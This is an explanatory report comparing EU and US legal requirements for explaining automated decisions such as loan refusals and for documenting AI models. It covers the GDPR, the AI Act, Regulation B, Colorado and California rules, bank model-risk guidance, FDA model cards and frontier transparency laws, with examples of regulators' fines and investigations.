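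A counterfactual suits this requirement fairly well because a company can find one by running the real model, but it might not be useful as advice. If the score relied on the factors the expert mentioned, the closest counterfactual for CK might have been a different address, or even a different sex. She could hardly act on that, but it would be valuable evidence if she wanted to contest the decision.

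*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the ruling, says the company must help people understand which of their data it used "and how they have been used". The matching sentence in the judgment mentions only which data were used. The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, since a list of inputs does not describe a procedure.

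The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

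This partly answers the objection from Bordt and colleagues that an applicant can't check an explanation written by her opponent. CK still can't run the model, and the Court did not say that she should receive the list of other people's scores. But an authority or judge may be able to compare the explanation with the real procedure for her, though only if somebody complains and pursues the case. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the Vienna court then still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must send her.

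### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, and it applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

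The biggest difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers a score but genuinely makes up her own mind, a refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still rely on Article 86. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, fully automated refusals will probably remain a matter for data protection law.

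The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not directly move Article 86's date, because that article is in a different chapter. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the chapter the Commission wanted to postpone. If those rules start later, Article 86 will probably have little practical effect until they do.

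### Specific reasons in American credit law

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. For credit, it requires adverse action notices, with detailed rules in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

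Regulation B applies whether a person or a model made the decision, including a machine-learning model. Under the official commentary, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with credit. Like the EU ruling, this requires explanations to be faithful, but only about which factors counted.

If the lender relied on a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

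In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about applying these rules to newer models. In the first, it said that having a model too complex to understand did not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In the second, it warned lenders not to rely on the sample checklist if the list did not reflect their real reasons, which is more likely when a model uses unusual data, such as what people buy. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

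The withdrawn circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The warning printed with the sample forms, against ticking the closest reason on the list, also remains. Applicants can also sue under the statute, and the regulation has no exception for a lender that says its model is too complicated to explain. The withdrawal probably matters more for enforcement than for lenders' legal duties, since lenders no longer have a public statement of how the federal regulator will treat complex models.

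### What a notice can now lead to

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, but not its rules on notices. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains the changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that harmed one sex or race much more than others, even if it had not intended to discriminate. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not include such a test, and that a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it stands in for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people with that trait.

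Refused applicants will get the same letters as before, but the letters are less useful for showing discrimination. Suppose a consumer group collects refusal letters from women and finds that most give "length of employment" as a reason. Letters alone have never proved an unlawful effect, because proving one requires figures for all applicants. But under the old rule, the CFPB could have used the pattern as a lead, obtained the lender's records, and checked whether length of employment predicted repayment well enough to justify its effect on women. Under the new rule, the CFPB can treat the pattern only as a possible sign of intent, and a stock phrase provides very little evidence of that.

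The same letters could still support a case elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig points out that states including New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, which courts and state agencies have read as allowing claims about unintended effects. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this the day the CFPB published its rule. Applicants can also bring such claims under the federal act, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute. So lenders would be unwise to stop checking whether the reasons they give differ between groups.

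### Colorado's 30-day explanation

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the old one's risk and impact assessments and relies mostly on notices and individual rights.

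The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by having a person make the final decision. General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. An employer that has a language model rank job applicants would normally be covered.

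People must get a notice before the company uses the system, though a prominent public notice is enough. The main duty comes after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price that is likely to limit access to the service. Within 30 days, the deployer has to send:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used
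- an explanation of the person's rights

Those rights are to have incorrect data corrected and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the system's output. The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores.

The list does not include reasons, so a company could arguably comply by writing only that an automated system had scored the application and recommended refusal. The state's draft rules would close this loophole. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the company to give specific principal reasons and, if one of them is a score, to disclose the number and the data behind it. In one example, a landlord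 asks a tenant for a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a system has given her a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage. The landlord would have to tell her the risk score and that it was based on her rental history and credit score.

The August draft would require deployers to be able to explain accurately the principal reasons for a decision. The CFPB's withdrawn circular took a similar position, but the draft would also cover jobs and housing. This requirement could be a serious obstacle to using language models for these decisions, since their written reasoning can omit what changed the answer.

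The draft requires less specificity. A statement that the decision was based on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. She wouldn't learn whether her length of employment had counted for or against her, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion, like the woman who had lived at her address for a year.

In Colorado, a lender doesn't have to send a second letter if its federal adverse action notice meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender would only have to add how to request more information and what rights the applicant has, and send the notice within 30 days of the decision. The draft would therefore add nothing to the federal rules on reasons for an ordinary loan refusal. It would make more difference to decisions that don't trigger a federal notice. In another of the draft's examples, a bank has to tell a customer that it is sending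 her overdue credit card account to debt collectors because a system has inferred from her location, credit score and payment history that she is unlikely to pay.

### The argument over the draft rules

Colorado revised its draft rules on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to much of the new version on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One dispute is over how to tell whether a system influenced a person's decision. Under the revised draft, the state would presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the output and reached the same result. The company could rebut this, for example by showing that the decision-maker had independently examined substantial information.

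Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may agree with an accurate system for her own reasons. That is true, but an applicant cannot find out what persuaded the reviewer, while the company can keep records of the review. People also often follow wrong advice from AI systems, as the experiments on trust found. It therefore seems reasonable to make the company produce the evidence.

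The Chamber also opposes naming every source of data, including data brokers, and giving people their scores when they ask for their data. It argues that people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. One applicant's score would reveal very little, but someone who collected thousands of scores and the underlying data could learn a good deal. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked the state for stronger rules.

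The rules were still in draft in late October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a hearing for 26 October and invited comments at least until then. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies may have little or no time to adapt. According to Crenshaw, the state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but has not defined those terms or made the promise binding.

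Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so individuals can't sue under it. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

### The xAI lawsuit

A lawsuit could delay enforcement further. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the 2024 law. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes. On 27 April the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until it had ruled on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling.

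Lawyers disagree about xAI's deadline for this request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave the company 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 law "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counts from the new law itself, which gives a deadline of 11 June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also treats new legislation as a possible trigger. Jenner & Block counts from the end of the rulemaking, which seems the more natural reading, since rulemaking can implement either law. If that reading is right and the attorney general adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file. Gibson's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), listed the case as ongoing on 1 June.

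It is also unclear whether the pause protects every company or only xAI. Jenner & Block describes it as protecting xAI, but the passage of the order that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes doesn't limit it to xAI. If the pause covers everyone, a company that sends no explanations in January may never face a state penalty for that month. The new law may also leave xAI with less to challenge, because it drops several of the old law's duties.

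### California's version

California's rules for automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado has no size limit. California's rules also apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company could therefore avoid California's rules by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, but that would not be enough to avoid Colorado's.

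Where the rules apply, people can find out more than in Colorado. Before using the system, the business must tell them how the system works and what would happen if they opted out. Afterwards, they can request the system's purpose, its output, how it processed their information to produce that output, and how the business used the output. These disclosures are closer to the European duty to explain the logic than to a list of reasons. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, including for certain hiring systems.

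California counts lending as a significant decision, but the rules may do little for loan applicants because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on how financial companies handle customers' data. Job applicants and tenants are likely to benefit more.

### The loan refusal under each law

The refused applicant in the loan example scored 580, and the lender's model automatically refuses anyone below 620. Suppose her letter gives the three stock reasons: delinquent credit obligations, excessive obligations in relation to income, and limited credit experience. Each law would treat that letter differently:

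| Law | Does it cover the refusal? | Are the three reasons enough? | What else must the lender provide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes | Yes, if they match what the model scored | Nothing more about the model |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, on request | Probably not | How her data led to the refusal, for example that matching the reference applicant's debt would have raised her score to 646 |
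| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the GDPR does not already give the same right | Probably not | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, under the August draft | A way to get details of the model and its data, and her rights to correction and human review |
| California | Probably not, because of the exemption for financial data | Not applicable | If the rules did apply, how the model processed her data, and her score, on request |

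If the model ignores income, the second reason would make the letter unlawful even under Regulation B, and the lender would have to replace it with an accurate one, such as "amount of existing debt".

If a loan officer genuinely reviewed each application, Regulation B would still apply, and so would Colorado's law as long as the score affected the outcome. The applicant would probably lose her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and Article 86 would matter more. California's rules would no longer cover the decision, even without the exemption.

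The laws also differ in how they help with wrong data. A credit bureau had reported some of the lender's young applicants as missing student loan payments when their loans were paused. If the lender sent one of them a letter listing missed payments as a reason for refusal, the letter would accurately report what the model scored, so it could satisfy Regulation B. Colorado's law would let her have the entry corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. The GDPR gives people in Europe a right to correct the data, and to contest the decision if it was fully automated. Under all three laws, the applicant has to spot the error herself.

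None of these laws specifies which applicant the lender should compare her with, so two honest lenders could lawfully give her different reasons. The kind of counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested avoids that choice, because it compares her score with the pass mark instead of with another applicant. The lender would still have to decide whether to tell her about her debt, her missed payments or both, since changing either would have got her the loan.

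## What documentation regulators require

A refusal letter covers one decision about one applicant, but a lender's regulators may want a record of the whole model, with much more detail than a model card usually has. EU law specifies what that record must contain, although for uses such as credit scoring the duty to keep it now starts only in December 2027. US bank regulators rely on guidance instead, which they replaced with a less demanding version in April 2026.

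### The European file for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for every high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the developer to write the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and be clear enough for a national authority to check.

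The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. If the lender in the loan example operated in the EU, its model card would cover some of them:

| The file must contain | The lender's model card has |
|---|---|
| Purpose, version and relation to earlier versions | Purpose and version only |
| Main design choices, with the reasons, assumptions and trade-offs behind them | Nothing |
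| Datasheets on the training data, including its origin, selection and cleaning | Number of loans, their dates and the share from young borrowers |
| Accuracy for the groups of people the system will be used on | Error rates by age |
| Test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible | A summary of results |
| Human oversight, and ways for deployers to interpret the outputs | Nothing |
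| Risk management and cybersecurity | One sentence about the harm from a wrong refusal |
| Changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it in use | Nothing |

The signed test reports are probably the most important addition. A model card can state an error rate of 13% without evidence, but signed reports would let an authority trace that figure to a particular test and the person who vouched for it. The reasons for design choices partly provide the project history that Selbst and Barocas wanted, though Annex IV doesn't ask for the options that the developers considered and dropped.

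The entry on interpreting outputs is the natural place to record how the lender produces its reasons for refusal, including the reference applicant and the groups of inputs. But Annex IV does not mention these details, and it is meant to help deployers, not applicants. A lender could arguably satisfy it by describing the screen its loan officers see.

The file is for national authorities and, for some systems, a notified body, an organisation approved to check products before sale. Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently need such a check, so no outsider will normally read a credit model's file before the lender starts using the model. The developer must keep the file available for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. A lender that launches a model in January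 2028 and replaces it two years later will still need the file in 2037. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the file through the supervising authority, but the Act gives applicants no right to see it.

Some deployers, including lenders that score individuals, must write their own assessment of how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights. They must complete it before they start using the system and send the results to the authority. The Commission published a draft template in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

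### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which delays most of the practical effect of Article 86.

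The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that its system complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A developer with no standard to follow must write more, because Annex IV then requires a detailed description of how the developer met each requirement by other means.

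Many existing systems will never need a file. If a system was already in use before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules cover it only if the developer significantly changes its design afterwards. The lender's version 3.2 came out in March 2026, so it would be exempt unless the lender made such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

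This exemption could discourage repairs. Suppose the lender first discovered in 2028 that a credit bureau had been reporting paused student loans as missed payments. The lender would need to correct the data and retrain the model, and the amendment doesn't say whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, the lender would have to produce the whole file because it fixed a fault, while a competitor that left the fault in place would not have to produce any documentation.

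Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She is largely right about documentation, since the amendment leaves the Annex IV list unchanged. However, small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, will be able to fill in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design and notified bodies must accept. The exemption for older systems is also more than a delay, because it has no end date for private companies.

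### The Model Documentation Form

Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, which were not postponed by the amendment described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *Article 53*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to document the model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The developer must also inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation or inform these businesses, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

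Most large developers meet these duties through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which covers release dates, architecture, size, types of input and output, licences, intended uses, the training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. Those businesses can learn what inputs the model accepts and what its licence allows, for example, but only the authorities can see computing power and energy use. Companies that sign the chapter also agree to keep each version for ten years and normally to answer a business's request for further information within 14 days.

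The form covers much of what frontier system cards leave out, and has a section on how the developer obtained and selected its data. System cards cover safety tests much better, which the Code deals with in a separate report for the most powerful models. A regulator would therefore want both the form and the system card. The public won't see the completed form unless the developer publishes it, because the Act makes whatever developers hand over confidential.

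Filling in the form does not prove that a developer has complied. The European Union's amendment states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer may use the Code to show how it meets its duties if the Commission has judged the Code adequate, but the AI Office can still find that the answers are wrong. Only a harmonised standard could give developers that presumption. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

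A bank that adapts a general chatbot to score loan applications legally becomes the developer of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it will have to write the full Annex IV file itself, about a model it didn't train. The original developer must then help by providing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But it doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and many developers will have good reason to include it. The bank then could not realistically complete the file and would be better off choosing another model.

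### What the AI Office has been able to demand since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 91* of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.

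If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* shows. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The July amendment adds powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these products, officials can enter offices, copy records, question staff, and order the company to explain the system and preserve its data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. National financial supervisors generally still oversee banks' own credit models.

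Without powers like these, the AI Office would have to trust what each developer wrote. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The request is reasonable, because a false figure on a form looks like a true one, and an inspector needs considerable expertise to detect it. The amendment says that the AI Office must have adequate resources for enforcement, but subject to the ordinary budget process, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff.

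### American banks: the guidance of 2011 and of 2026

For 15 years, US banks documented their models according to guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 these two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The two compare as follows:

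| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limits and its main assumptions | "Adequate" |
| Independent challenge | Expected | Expected |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's risk and use call for |
| Explainability | Implied | "Interpretability measures" are one possible check |
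| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank departs from it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone |

Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Under SR 26-2, these people should have the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to make changes happen. Without that standing, the head of consumer credit could ignore a reviewer who correctly identifies the under-25 error rate as a defect.

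The documentation standard has become much weaker. SR 26-2 has two sentences on documentation, which describe how it can help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and repair its models, but don't specify what the documents should contain. The old test was demanding because a reader unfamiliar with the model had to be able to understand it from the documentation. The lender's published card would probably have failed that test, since it lists three inputs without explaining how the model combines them. SR 26-2 also describes an inventory of models as "common industry practice", whereas the 2011 text said banks should keep one.

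SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, accepting that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. This suits a model made of hundreds of decision trees, which has little theory to examine. But it also means that a bank could validate such a model by showing that it predicts as well as another, without anyone finding out how it works.

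The OCC had a more explicit test until April 2026. Its 2021 handbook booklet for examiners called for a judgment on whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the booklet, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The new guidance also covers less. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A points-based scorecard probably still counts, because a regression produced the points, even though a clerk could add them up. The guidance doesn't cover language models that assess loan applications. The regulators explain that generative and agentic AI are new and changing quickly, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. This is rather odd, since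 banks now have federal guidance on documenting an ordinary credit model but none for a system that is much harder to explain. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

A Federal Reserve footnote limits the promise not to criticise banks. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to an unsafe practice or a violation of law, such as inaccurate reasons in refusal letters. For American lenders, the pressure to understand a credit model now comes more from the duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons than from bank supervision.

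### Whether strict rules would keep out complex models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues made the main argument for relaxing such rules in a 2025 review of guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of the documents mentioned explainability by name, but most implied it. Under this guidance, banks should document a model's logic and assumptions, senior managers should understand the model well enough to challenge it, and independent reviewers should confirm that its design is sound. Nobody can fully do this for a deep neural network, so a supervisor who applied the rules strictly would have to forbid its use.

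Banks have to apply the rules more strictly to riskier models, and complexity is one of the things that makes a model risky, so the strictest explanation requirements apply to the models that are hardest to explain. The United Arab Emirates has the strictest rules on models from outside suppliers, and treats a model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

Their solution is to let some models fall short of the standard, under conditions. First, the developer would have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability requirement if the shortfall was limited and the model was clearly and significantly better than the simpler alternatives. In return the bank would accept safeguards, such as:

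- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, including tests by outsiders
- closer monitoring, stricter control of data and more human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if a serious flaw appears

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, one suggestion is to limit the model to certain kinds of loan or apply a stricter output floor. A floor prevents the bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement too far below the regulator's standard formula. If the formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the international Basel III floor of 72.5% would require the bank to hold €72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for models they can't fully understand, the bank would need €85 million. It would still gain from having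 a better model, but the floor would limit how far an undetected error could lower its capital requirement.

The floor is the most convincing of these safeguards, because it works even if nobody understands the model. Human oversight is less reassuring, because people in the trust experiments often followed wrong advice, and they would have even less basis for spotting errors in a model that nobody could explain. But a floor protects only the bank and its depositors, not applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. A waiver for a lending model would therefore need another safeguard, such as a test of whether the refusal letters are accurate.

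SR 26-2 removes the obstacle that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, but it doesn't adopt their proposal that supervisors set a standard and grant exceptions in return for safeguards. The American regulators have no enforceable standard from which to grant an exception, and a bank with a complex model can choose its own safeguards.

### Model cards in American healthcare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is one of the few regulators to recommend a model card by name. In January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, it suggests a card as a way to organise the information given to users, and provides a worked example. The card would describe the device's intended use and users, its inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its performance and its known limitations. It would also cover how the developer monitors and updates the model.

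The guidance isn't binding, and a company may present the same information in another form. The card is only a small part of what the FDA sees. To get permission to sell the device, the company must also submit the evidence behind the card, including how it tested the device and how well the device worked for different groups of patients. A regulator has therefore examined the underlying data before any doctor reads the summary, which isn't true of most published cards. An ordinary card for an X-ray model might not name the hospitals and scanners that the images came from.

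A separate rule covers electronic health records. Since 1 January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply with it, such as a score for the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The list includes uses to avoid, the data behind the tool, the steps taken to make it fair, tests on outside data, and the schedule for updates. A developer that doesn't comply can lose its certification, and many hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

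In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. They stay in force until the department adopts a final rule, so hospitals and developers need to check whether it has done so before they rely on the list. If the requirements are removed, the effect will be greatest for predictive tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. For these tools, hospitals would have to negotiate the same information into their contracts with suppliers.

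### Transparency reports from frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The basic report includes the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

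Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps they took under their published safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes smaller harms, such as bias in lending.

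A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information, so companies like Anthropic had to change little. But the law makes it harder to excuse a late card, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a missing one, as with GPT-4.1. The report is due by release, and whether one is required depends on computing power, not on whether the company thinks the model can do anything new.

A report that complies with SB 53 could still omit most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, because the law doesn't require error rates, results by group or a description of the training data. Companies may also remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, though they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more than its list of required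 contents, because it lets the state take action over such statements in a system card. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. That same month, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 continues to apply unless Congress or a court overrides it.

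### The requirements compared

| Document | Main reader | Required content | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for high-risk systems | National authorities, and notified bodies for some systems | Design choices, data, signed tests, accuracy by group, oversight, risk management, monitoring | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
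| EU documentation for general-purpose models | AI Office on request, and businesses building on the model | Training, testing, data, computing power, energy, permitted uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| US bank model documentation (SR 26-2) | The bank's own reviewers, and examiners | No fixed list | None for departing from the guidance | 17 April 2026 |
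| FDA model card | Clinicians and patients | Intended use, data, performance, limitations, updates | None for leaving out the card | Recommended in draft guidance of January 2025 |
| US health-record information on predictive tools | Clinicians | 31 items, including uses to avoid, fairness and outside tests | Loss of certification | 1 January 2025, with removal proposed in December 2025 |
| California transparency report | The public | Intended uses and restrictions, plus risk assessments from larger companies | Up to $1 million per violation, for larger companies | 1 January 2026 |

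## How regulators and courts use explanations and cards as evidence

Regulators and courts mostly look at explanations and cards after someone complains. Data protection authorities have fined banks for explaining too little, while a New York regulator cleared a bank whose records withstood its review. In California, the parents of a teenager who died have quoted a company's system card in their case against it. Most of these disputes have been settled or are ongoing, so there are few rulings on how much a card or an explanation proves.

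### Fines for not explaining a refusal

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons for an automatic credit card rejection, according to the city's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. The bank was Deutsche Kreditbank, and the customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had sent only general information about its scoring procedure. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

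Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for not adequately explaining why its software had rejected credit card applications. The authority's own announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), describes several customers with good credit who were rejected and asked for the reasons. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted the fine.

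Both fines were large by local standards. Berlin's was 55% of the total its authority imposed that year, and Hamburg's was 63% of its authority's total up to September.

In both cases the offence was the missing explanation, so neither authority needed to prove that a refusal was wrong, although the customers' good credit made the refusals look odd. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so a bank that cannot reconstruct its reasons would struggle to do so even if those reasons were good. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a general description of a scoring method would be even harder to defend.

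### Records that cleared a bank

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, had set both limits, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference.

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications. In the regression, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or resulting from a neutral rule.

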